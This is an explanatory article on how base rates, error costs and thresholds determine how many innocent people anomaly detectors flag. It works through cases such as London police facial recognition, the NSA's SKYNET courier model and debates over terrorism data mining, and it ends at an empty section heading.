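# Base rates and threshold setting when anomaly detectors nominate people for action

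## What happens when a detector puts a person forward for action?

Anomaly detection is the automated search for records that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, and network engineers use it to spot intruders. Governments, armies, police forces and companies apply the same or closely related methods to people. The software, called the detector, gives each person in a population a score. Anyone who scores at or above a cut-off, the threshold, is referred to an official who may open an investigation, stop a payment, send officers to the person's home or, in war, order a strike. Each name the detector puts forward is called a flag or, in military usage, a nomination. Every such system flags some people wrongly, and how many depends only partly on the quality of the software.

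### The stages from screening to appeal

Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker in London, went through the whole sequence, as two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), describe in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, was using live facial recognition near London Bridge station. The screened population was everyone who walked past the cameras. The software turned their faces into numbers, compared them with the faces on a watchlist of people the police wanted to find, and gave each comparison a likeness score.

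Each police force chooses its threshold in advance. Scores run from 0 to 1, and POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 0.6 as the threshold in some police systems. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records 0.64 for the force's deployments this year. When Liberty Investigates reported on the issue in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, no law specified what threshold forces should use. If a face scores below the threshold against everyone on the list, as almost all do, the system deletes its biometric data at once.

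Thompson's face scored above the threshold when the software compared it with a picture of his brother. The brother was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson, so the software had flagged the alleged victim as the suspect. The match then went to human review, in which officers look at both images and decide what to do. The review led the officers to doubt that Thompson was the man on the list, but they still stopped him, questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest.

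The last stage is appeal. In May 2024 Thompson went to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The Met rewrote its policy that September and agreed in December to pay Thompson a settlement. The settlement resolved the part of the claim about his own stop, so no court ruled on it. In the rest of the case, the claimants argued that the new policy left too much to officers' discretion. The court upheld the policy on 21 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology, and the claimants had not asked them to decide whether its use was proportionate.

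Other systems go through the same stages, but the details differ. A benefits agency screens its claimants, collects payroll and address records, and acts by sending a letter or stopping a payment. Some agencies shorten the review or leave it out. Appeal varies most, because a person killed in a strike cannot appeal, whereas a claimant can get the money back with interest.

### Four kinds of detector

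People tend to call facial recognition and several other techniques "anomaly detection", but a high score means something different in each.

Outlier detection looks for people who are unlike most others. Statisticians have not agreed on what an outlier is. The *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), a review of earlier reviews, found that most of them call the definition vague and dependent on the application. One common definition, which *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) reproduces, is an observation so far from the others "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". Even in that paper's basic example, where the true value of a quantity is 100, an analyst has to choose a model of normal data and a threshold. A high score therefore means that a person is unusual according to the model of normal that somebody chose.

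Most people who behave unusually have innocent reasons. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, describe bank customers who keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket. If such a customer buys groceries with the petrol card, that ordinary purchase can trigger an alarm. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) notes that anomalies, though rare by definition, are plentiful in absolute terms because the world contains so many objects and interactions. The most unusual 1% of a million people are 10,000 people, even if none of the million has ever broken a law. A detector can also miss a fraudster who takes care to behave like other customers.

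A detector can instead look for similarity to known cases. Investigators label past records as fraudulent or legitimate, and a model trained on those labels scores new people by how closely they resemble the fraudulent group. Bolton and Hand point out that this requires confidence in the labels. Frauds that nobody noticed enter the training data as legitimate transactions, and investigators may never learn how many there are. The method also finds only the types of fraud that have happened before. A high score means that someone resembles the people investigators caught, who may differ from the people who committed fraud.

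A person's contacts can make them resemble a known fraudster. Telephone companies found that fraudsters whose accounts they had cut off would often call the same numbers from new accounts, so they began to treat a link to those numbers as grounds for suspicion. A fraudster's innocent relatives presumably call some of those numbers too, so they could also come under suspicion.

Data matching needs no model of behaviour. A computer compares two sets of records about the same person, such as a payroll and a list of benefit claimants, and reports any conflicts. Often the result is only a match or no match, with no graded score. The UK government runs a large programme of this type. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* states that a match may indicate an inconsistency, but that nobody can assume fraud, error or any other explanation until a person has investigated. The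 claimant may have lied, but it is also possible that a clerk mistyped a number or that only one office heard about a change of address.

Biometric matching, the technique that flagged Thompson, compares a person's body with a stored image. The score is about who the person is and doesn't measure their conduct. Brothers often look alike, so a high score for Thompson against his brother's picture was a reasonable measure of likeness, and the mistake was to infer from it that he was his brother.

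Large systems mix these techniques, and a reviewer who sees only a score may not know which one produced it. A score for similarity to known cases can approximate the probability of guilt, to the extent that the old labels are correct. Scores from the other techniques cannot do so without further evidence. Bolton and Hand say that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud, and they generally advise using scores to direct closer investigation.

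### Counting right and wrong flags

Whatever the technique, every person screened ends up in one of four groups. Take a population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the trait that the operator is looking for. These are the true cases, and their share of the population, here 0.1%, is the base rate. Suppose that the operator sets a fairly loose threshold, with these results:

| | True case | Not a true case | Total |
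|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 800 correct flags | 9,990 false alarms | 10,790 |
| **Not flagged** | 200 misses | 989,010 correctly left alone | 989,210 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Three rates summarise the table, each with a different denominator. The detection rate is the share of true cases that the detector flags (800 of 1,000, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else that it flags (9,990 of 999,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases (800 of 10,790, or about 7.4%). A tighter threshold moves people from the upper row to the lower. It might leave 500 correct flags and about 500 false alarms, which would raise precision to about 50% but miss 300 more true cases.

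Vendors and officials like to give a single figure for accuracy, and "99% accurate" can stand for quite different things in this population.

| What "99% accurate" may mean | What follows for the 1,000,000 people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The detector sorts 99% of all people correctly | 10,000 errors of both types together | Whether it finds anyone: a detector that never flags a soul reaches 99.9% |
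| It flags 99% of true cases | 990 correct flags, 10 misses | The number of false alarms |
| It leaves alone 99% of those who are not true cases | 9,990 false alarms | The number of misses |
| 99% of the people it flags are true cases | 1 false alarm in every 100 flags | The number of misses: it may flag 100 people and miss 901 true cases |

The loose threshold classifies 98.98% of people correctly, so a vendor could advertise it as 99% accurate even though about 93 of every 100 flags are wrong. When fraud is rare, even a detector that catches 99% of frauds and clears 99% of legitimate records flags mostly legitimate ones. Bolton and Hand calculate that if 1 record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 records this detector flags will be fraudulent. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

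Police figures show the same ambiguity. On 9 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police's cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned an estimated 7,720 faces and raised nine alerts, one of them false. The force's log gives the false alert rate as 0.01%, which is the share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, it is 11%. Both figures are correct, but an officer deciding how far to trust the next alert needs the percentage of alerts that are false.

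The force did well on both measures over a longer period. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%, and that the false-positive rate was 0.0003%. A detector for a rare trait can therefore produce a list with few innocent people on it if its false-positive rate is low enough.

A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee a useful list either. In February 2026, British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition in London railway stations, with a watchlist of people wanted by police or courts or living under court-ordered conditions. *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations Nets Zero* (McKay, 2026) reports that by July the cameras had scanned more than half a million faces, at a cost of about £321,000, and raised one alert, which was for the wrong person. The false-alarm rate was roughly 0.0002%, and the precision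 was zero. A Met pilot in Croydon also produced a single false alert, with more than 470,000 people walking past the cameras, but police made an arrest every 35 minutes during that pilot (Metropolitan Police, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*).

One alert is too few for a firm estimate of precision. The railway result is also hard for outsiders to explain. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations, or perhaps some did and the software missed them. We can't tell which, because nobody records the wanted people who walk by without an alert. Operators can usually count false alarms by checking each flag, but they won't find the misses unless someone looks for them.

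### Who counts as a true case

All of these rates depend on how someone defined the trait before any software was used. For the Met, an alert is true if the person is on the watchlist. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, all 15 alerts were true by that definition. Officers arrested two people, dealt with one in some other way and took no action over the remaining 12. Across 2024–25, 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests, so precision was 46% if a true alert is one that leads to an arrest, compared with 99.5% under the Met's definition. Arrest is not obviously the better measure, because the police also stop people under court-ordered restrictions to check that they are complying, and let them go if they are. But readers will misread the 99.5% figure if they take "true alert" to mean "caught a criminal".

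The boundary of what counts as fraud is also unclear. Some cardholders run up bills they never intend to pay and then declare bankruptcy. Bolton and Hand explain that banks generally record these losses as ordinary bad debt and often leave them out of their fraud figures. They cite one estimate of $2.65 billion for such losses in 1992, about three times a contemporary estimate of $850 million a year for credit card fraud in the United States. The size of the country's fraud problem therefore depended heavily on whether these losses were counted as fraud.

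Membership of an armed group is even harder to define. A narrow definition covers people who fight under the group's orders. A wider one includes people who drive, cook or keep accounts for the fighters. If the group governs territory, a definition based on its payroll can also include teachers and clerks.

Widening the definition of a member has two effects. The first is that precision rises even though the flagged people and their conduct stay the same. Suppose the loose threshold has flagged 10,790 people as members, 800 of them correctly, and 1,000 of the rest are clerks on the group's payroll. If the operator now counts clerks as members, precision rises from 7.4% to 16.7%.

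The list changes once the detector uses the new definition. A model trained on data about clerks will flag people with regular salaries and office hours, including people with no connection to the group. Each person added to a watchlist adds a face that a passer-by may happen to resemble. The Met's list grew from 16,843 names on 6 January 2026 to 18,749 on 30 August.

Once the definition is fixed, three factors together determine how many people a given detector wrongly flags. The base rate limits the detector's precision at any threshold. How bad a false alarm is compared with a miss gives the operator a reason to set the threshold higher or lower. A throughput goal, meaning a target or expectation for how many flags, cases or strikes the organisation produces in a period, can override that reason, because lowering the threshold is the quickest way to get more names.

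## Why are most people flagged for a rare trait innocent?

When a trait is rare, a detector screens far more people who lack it than people who have it, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. In the example of 1,000,000 people, the loose threshold flags 80% of the 1,000 true cases and 1% of the 999,000 others. That is 800 true cases and 9,990 innocent people, so precision is only 7.4%. Even the tight threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, flags about as many innocent people as true cases. "Innocent" here means only that a person lacks the trait the operator is looking for.

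### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same calculation works for a population of any size once shares replace the counts:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

This is Bayes' rule applied to flags. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of true cases for each person who is not one. Before any screening, the odds that a randomly chosen person is a true case are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

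odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

At the loose threshold, the likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 1%, or 80. This raises the odds from 1:999 to 80:999, which is again a probability of 7.4%. At the tight threshold, the ratio is 50% ÷ 0.05%, or 1,000, which raises the odds to 1,000:999, almost exactly even.

The likelihood ratio belongs to the detector and its threshold, while the starting odds depend on whom the operator chooses to screen. The same detector can therefore be nearly always right in one population and nearly always wrong in another, even if its two rates stay the same:

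| Base rate | Precision at the loose threshold | Precision at the tight threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 1% |

A vendor who tests the loose detector on a file in which half the records are known frauds will measure a precision of almost 99%. That figure is correct for the test file but useless to an agency whose claimants are nearly all honest.

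### Why the false-alarm rate matters most

If engineers improve the loose detector until it misses nobody, it flags 1,000 true cases and the same 9,990 others, and precision rises only from 7.4% to 9.1%. If they instead leave the detection rate at 80% and cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, precision rises to 44%. The false-alarm rate has more room to improve, since it can fall tenfold more than once, while a detection rate of 80% can grow by only a quarter before it reaches 100%. As a rule of thumb, at least half the flags will be right only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than the base rate multiplied by the detection rate. For a trait that 1 person in 1,000 has, and a detector that finds 80% of the people who have it, that limit is 0.08%.

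Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how strict this limit is for software that detects computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging a probability. Axelsson's example is a small network with a couple of dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Only 1 record in 50,000 therefore belongs to an intrusion. If a detector flags all of those records and raises a false alarm on 1 record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms will be right. If it flags only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms will still be right. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% will be right, even with perfect detection.

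Axelsson compared this standard with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been genuine. This group included every anomaly detector in the comparison. A few other systems came close to the standard, including one that looked for the signatures of known attacks. Axelsson acknowledged that the figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption. Nobody had good figures for the real rate, so Axelsson concluded only that it was still unproven whether detectors could meet the standard.

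Comparing people on many attributes at once can push the false-alarm rate close to zero only if all of the attributes have to match. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an example in which an innocent person has roughly a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of matching a profile exactly. If the operator instead accepts a match on some minimum number of attributes, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, with about 226 false alerts expected across the population.

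### The search for couriers in Pakistan

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, faced this problem on a large scale when it searched Pakistan's phone records for people carrying messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Its analysts described the program, called SKYNET, in slides dated June 2012. Former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them in *SKYNET* (2015).

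The analysts had records of when, where and with whom people used their phones. They used these records to compute 80 measures of behaviour, such as how much a phone travelled, for about 55 million phone identifiers. The number of people was probably smaller, because one person can have several identifiers. The analysts wanted to find strangers who used their phones the way known couriers did, even if they had never been in contact with one.

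They knew of seven couriers. To test the detector, they trained it on six of them and on ordinary phones, then used it to score the seventh. They repeated this until each courier had been left out once. To measure false alarms, they used 100,000 identifiers drawn at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

Their first detector scored phones by how close they came to the couriers' average behaviour. With the threshold set to catch half of the couriers, it flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.18%. To get more training examples, the analysts then collected phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with travel patterns they found interesting. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, but the detector still missed half of the couriers.

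Across 55 million identifiers, a false alarm rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. The number of correct flags would depend on how many couriers there were, and the slides contain no estimate of that number.

| Assumed number of courier phones | Correct flags | Precision at a 0.18% false-alarm rate | Precision at a 0.008% false-alarm rate |
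|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

At the better rate, half the flags would have been right only if al-Qaeda's leaders had had about 8,800 courier phones, which seems far too many for a small group of men in hiding.

The rates are also uncertain. In a sample of 100,000, a rate of 0.008% is eight phones, and with only seven couriers, the threshold that catches half of them depends heavily on the middle courier's score. The extra training data made the results slightly worse on another of the analysts' measures, which is higher when a detector ranks a held-out courier near the very top of the list.

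The analysts also tried a test that didn't depend on the seven. They scored all 55 million identifiers and counted how many of the 500 highest were "tasked", meaning the NSA had already selected them for surveillance. There were 21, about 33 times the average of 0.64 expected among 500 identifiers drawn at random. The analysts concluded they were on the right track.

The detector had certainly found something, but it may have been picking out people who travel in the regions that interest the NSA, rather than couriers. A rate of 0.64 in 500 means that the NSA had tasked about 1 active phone in 780. If the same share held among all 55 million, it had tasked around 70,000 phones, few of which can have belonged to couriers.

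In one of the analysts' own examples, the highest score among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore went to one they thought belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. A journalist who covers militants has good reason to make some of the same journeys as their couriers. If the NSA had already tasked his phone and it ranked in the top 500, the test counted it as a success. The test could not distinguish undiscovered couriers from ordinary travellers among the owners of the 479 untasked phones in the top 500.

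### What the slides prove

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published a critical analysis of the slides. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeats the analysis's most serious charge in its title. Ars Technica had consulted Patrick Ball, the director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Ball objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test a model on, and said that if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing, its assessment was worthless. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports that he called the random forest a good algorithm but considered the training data insufficient and unrepresentative.

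The objection about reusing records does not apply to the couriers, since the analysts held each one out in turn, but it may apply to the random phones. The slides don't show whether the analysts measured false alarms on phones they had also used to train the software. If they did, the true rate was higher than 0.18%. Ball's point about unrepresentative data is harder to answer, because the NSA had identified these seven couriers, and those it had missed may have behaved less conspicuously.

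Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts that the journalist Martin Robbins, replying to Ars Technica in *The Guardian*, questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets. Just Security thought the program probably did not select targets by itself, and that its results were more likely one of several sources of intelligence. The NSA's analysts had called their findings preliminary. Popular Science puts the number of people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, so the United States cannot have attacked everyone on a list with 99,000 false alarms.

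The slides are therefore good evidence that most of the people flagged would not have been couriers, but they neither establish nor rule out a link between a score and any death. As Just Security pointed out, an uncertain score can still influence a decision that rests on several sources.

### Is screening for terrorists useless?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials and researchers proposed searching huge collections of government and commercial records for signs of terrorist plots. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, Schneier (2006) argued against this with a calculation. He assumed that ten of a trillion calls, purchases and other events each year were part of real plots, and that the detector had a false-alarm rate of 1%. Police would then have to investigate 27 million false leads a day. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would leave them with about 2,750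 a day.

Schneier counted every suspicious event as a separate investigation, although many alarms would concern the same people, so his totals overstate the work. His comparison with credit card fraud is stronger. Thieves misuse about 1% of cards each year, they tend to buy similar things, and a false alarm leads to a phone call from the bank. Terrorist plots are rare and varied, and a false alarm can do far more harm to an innocent person.

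Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that predictive data mining is poorly suited to finding terrorists, largely because attacks share no common pattern. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the paper. They argued that models of card fraud learn from many thousands of examples a year, whereas major terrorist attacks come every few years and each one is different. If investigators flag anything unusual instead, terrorists can escape by behaving normally. Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects and follow their connections. Before the 2001 attacks, the government already suspected two of the hijackers, who had lived in San Diego under their real names.

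The strongest technical reply predates both critiques. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that critics imagined a system that classifies each person once, in isolation, as a yes or a no. They simulated 5,000 people in groups of five, in which either everyone was a terrorist or nobody was. A first pass gave each person an unreliable score, and a second averaged it with the scores of that person's contacts. An innocent person who scored high by chance usually had low-scoring contacts, which lowered the average, so the second pass produced fewer false alarms at any given detection rate. Another version examined the contacts of only the top-scoring 2% and those linked to them. It performed less well, but needed complete records on only about 10% of the population.

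Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that this improvement depends on certain conditions. Averaging does not help find a terrorist who acts alone. It can also make results worse if the detector mistakes a trait shared by a family or community for a sign of guilt, because the contacts' high scores then seem to confirm one another. Terrorists were also far more common in the simulation than in reality. One group in 50 was guilty, while the paper puts the real share of potential terrorists in the United States below 1 in 10,000 even on extremely high estimates. A better likelihood ratio might carry over to the rarer trait, but precision would be lower.

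Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, answered Jonas and Harper directly before the US Senate in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). Taipale accepted the arithmetic of false alarms. A detector that is 99.9% accurate, applied to 300 million people including 3,000 terrorists, would flag about 300,000 innocent people and 2,997 terrorists. But Taipale argued that investigators need not treat a flag as a final judgement. They could screen in stages, looking more closely at fewer people each time, and a later check that uses independent evidence would again multiply the odds that those still flagged are terrorists.

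In Taipale's example, a flag raises the chance that someone is a terrorist from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Statisticians call this improvement over random selection, here a thousandfold, "lift". About 99 of every 100 people flagged are still innocent. A list with such high lift is a good place to start looking, but its low precision makes it a bad basis for an arrest.

A case that Jonas and Harper use against data mining shows both properties. Soon after the 2001 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records and listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Five were among the hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99% of the list was wrong. But there were only 19 hijackers in a country of almost 300 million, so hijackers were about 66,000 times more common on the list than in the population. Ethnicity and religion were key elements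 of Asher's search, and he already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, so we shouldn't expect a search made before an attack to do nearly as well.

The two sides were closer on how to use such lists than their rhetoric suggested. Taipale quotes an earlier remark by Jonas that data mining can help officials decide which of several hundred thousand people with expired visas to look at first. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a committee report advising the US government, concluded that automated identification of terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable. It considered pattern searches useful mainly for helping people direct scarce investigators, and said that no one should make an arrest or deny a person's rights based on a data-mining result alone.

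Researchers still disagreed about whether any pattern could provide useful lift before an attack. Taipale suggested training detectors on more common activities that may precede one, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. That would supply more examples, but most identity thieves have nothing to do with terrorism, so terrorists would still be rare among the people flagged. Jensen and colleagues had only a simulation, and Taipale acknowledged that real systems needed more research. The critics were right that a flag does not prove someone is a terrorist, but the arithmetic did not support their broader claim that screening cannot even help prioritize leads.

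### When nobody knows the base rate

All these calculations rest on guesses about how many terrorists, plots or intrusions there are. For a rare trait, the number of flags can hardly ever be used to estimate the base rate, because false alarms so outnumber correct flags that a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimate. In the running example, the loose threshold flags 1.079% of the population. An analyst who knows that the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate exactly 1% can work back to the correct base rate of 0.1%. If the analyst believes that the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, the same count of flags implies a base rate of 0.23%, and if 1.08%, there appear to be no true cases at all.

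A more useful approach is to calculate how common the trait would have to be for the flags to reach a given precision. For half of SKYNET's flags to be correct, Pakistan would have needed about 8,800 courier phones at the lower false-alarm rate and about 197,000 at the higher one. An official who cannot estimate the number of couriers can still judge whether 197,000 is credible. Officials can also use an upper limit on the base rate to find the highest possible precision. If fewer than 1 in 10,000 people are potential terrorists, a detector with the running example's tight threshold cannot achieve a precision above about 9%.

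Analysts can also choose between detectors without knowing the base rate. Jensen and colleagues recommend plotting each detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If one detector finds more true cases than another at every false-alarm rate, it is better whatever the base rate. When the curves cross, as they often do, analysts commonly compare the total area under each. This can mislead when the trait is rare, because the area includes thresholds that would flag a third of the population. An operator looking for one person in 10,000 needs to compare the detectors at the far left of the plot, where the false-alarm rate is very low.

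Once a detector is running, its operator can measure precision without estimating the base rate, by properly investigating a random sample of the people it flags. If 7 of 100 are true cases, precision is probably around 7%. The NSA could in principle have done this with its 500 highest-scoring phones. Instead, it counted how many of them it had already tasked, which was much easier but measured agreement with its earlier suspicions rather than precision.

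## How should the threshold follow from the costs of the two errors?

To set the threshold, the operator has to consider both the list's precision and how the harm done by a false alarm compares with the harm done by a miss. A list on which 93 of every 100 people are innocent may still be useful if the operator will only send each of them a letter, but even a list that is half wrong may be far too unreliable if the operator will cut off their income.

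### Weighing the two errors for one person

Suppose that a person has probability p of being a true case. If officials act, they make a mistake only if the person is innocent, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), where C stands for cost. If they do nothing, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Acting has the lower expected cost when

p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

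*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out this rule for machine learning. To apply it, officials need only the cost ratio, which is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If the ratio is 1, they should act above a probability of 50%. If it is 9, they should act above 10%, and if it is 99, above 1%. It can therefore make sense to act against someone who is probably innocent. The costs need not be financial, and Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

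The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the people to whom the detector assigns a probability of 3% are true cases. Many scores are not calibrated. A model trained on data in which half the records are frauds produces probabilities that are right only at that base rate, and Elkan gives a formula for converting them to another. If 1 person in 1,000 is a true case, a score of 90% from this model corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%, and a real probability of 3% corresponds to a score of about 97%.

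The simple formula also assumes that correct decisions have no costs or benefits. When they do, the general version uses the difference in cost between the wrong decision and the right one for each kind of person. In Elkan's illustration, a bank that declines a card payment loses $20 if the payment was legitimate, by annoying a customer, and gains $20 if it was fraudulent, because it may have prevented further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should decline a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

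Cost calculations can easily go wrong when they measure gains and losses from different starting points. Elkan found this mistake in the cost table published with a set of German loan data. A benefits agency would make a similar mistake if it recorded a fraudulent payment as money saved when it stopped the payment and as money lost when it didn't. This counts the same money twice, which roughly halves the threshold if it is already low.

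### The tight and loose thresholds compared

In the running example, moving from the tight threshold to the loose one finds 300 more true cases and wrongly flags about 9,490 more people, or about 32 false alarms for each extra true case. The move is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than about 32 false alarms. The formula gives the same answer, because a cost ratio of 32 means acting above a probability of 1 ÷ 33, or about 3%, and about 3% of the 9,790 people added to the list are true cases (the marginal precision).

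The loose list has about 12.5 false alarms for each correct flag, so it is better than flagging nobody if a miss is worse than 12.5 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the list does more good than harm, but the operator would do better still to drop the names that only the loose threshold adds. An official who looked at the list only as a whole could easily overlook this.

The 3% is an average across the people added, and those just below the tight threshold are more likely to be true cases than those just above the loose one. An operator with a cost ratio of 32 who could choose any threshold would therefore set it between the two, at the score where a person has a 3% chance of being a true case.

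The best threshold also corresponds to a point on the ROC curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. As Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, explain, it is the point where

slope of the curve = [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] ÷ cost ratio

Between the two thresholds, the detection rate rises by 30 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 0.95, so the average slope is 31.6. The odds against a random person being a true case are 999 to 1, so loosening the threshold is worthwhile if a miss is more than 999 ÷ 31.6, or about 31.6, times as bad as a false alarm. This matches the slope only by coincidence. With the same slope, a miss would have to be more than about 3 times as bad at a base rate of 1 in 100, and more than about 317 times as bad at 1 in 10,000.

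### Net benefit

Doctors face the same choice when they decide how high a patient's risk must be before they treat. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to compare the options in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, counts the correct flags and subtracts the false alarms after converting them into the same unit:

net benefit = (correct flags ÷ people screened) − (false alarms ÷ people screened) × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

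Here t is the probability above which the operator would act, and t ÷ (1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio. The results for the million people in the running example are below, in true cases per million. Flagging nobody gives zero.

| Cost ratio | Act above | Net benefit, tight threshold | Net benefit, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 0 | −9,190 |
| 10 | 9% | 450 | −199 |
| 32 | 3% | 484 | 488 |
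| 100 | 1% | 495 | 700 |

If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, using the tight threshold is as good as finding 450 true cases with no false alarms, while using the loose one is worse than having no detector. Vickers and Elkin recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, which helps an operator who can't say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Officials who disagree over whether a miss is as bad as 5 false alarms or 25 can still agree on the tight threshold, because it does better throughout that range.

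### Capping one error instead

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, warn that it is sometimes "difficult or immoral" to assign a cost to each error. They compare the cost rule with the Neyman-Pearson rule, under which the operator caps one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible. The operator doesn't have to decide how many false alarms a miss is worth. In the running example, the operator would use the tight threshold if the false-alarm rate were capped at 0.05%, and the loose one if it were capped at 1%.

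Somebody still has to decide which error to cap. Feng and colleagues cap the rate at which a classifier misses rare cases, which does not limit the number of false alarms. The uncapped error can be very large. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) capped one error rate at 25% on the COMPAS data, a set of American records used to study predictions of reoffending. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the other error rate was typically well above 25%.

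Their solution is to let the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided, which typically kept both error rates below 25% among the people it did classify. An operator who nominates people for action could do this with two thresholds, collecting more evidence on anyone who scores between them. The guarantee doesn't cover the undecided people, so it is of little use if most people end up in that group.

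A cap on the false-alarm rate also doesn't account for the base rate, so in a population where the trait is rarer, an operator can stay under the cap and still flag mostly people without the trait.

### One score, several actions

The costs of the two errors depend on the action officials take, so each action needs its own threshold, even if they all use the same score. Suppose an overlooked fraud costs a benefits agency 100 units. A letter asking for documents would recover 60 units, and suspending the payment would recover all 100. The letter would cost an honest claimant 1 unit of trouble, while the suspension, which may mean missed rent, would cost 50.

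On these invented figures, the agency should send a letter to anyone whose probability of fraud is above 1.6%. If suspension were its only option, it should suspend payments above 33%. But because it can send a letter, suspending instead recovers only 40 units more from a fraudster and does 49 units more harm to an honest claimant, which raises the threshold for suspension to 55%. When a milder measure works fairly well, the agency should therefore require stronger evidence for the harsher one. The average person on the loose list, with a probability of 7.4%, and the average person on the tight list, at 50%, should both get a letter.

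For a military strike, suppose that commanders count only the deaths of people who are not fighters, and that a fighter they spare would go on to kill four people. Under the formula, they could strike whenever the probability that the target is a fighter exceeds 20%. If each strike also killed one bystander on average, even correct strikes would cause deaths that count, and the threshold would rise to 40%. To justify striking someone with a 3% probability of being a fighter, the commanders would have to believe that a spared fighter would kill more than 32 people, even with no bystanders at risk.

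Many people would reject 20% as grounds for killing someone, even if they accepted every number in the example. They may think that other things matter besides the number of deaths.

### Objections to trading one error against the other

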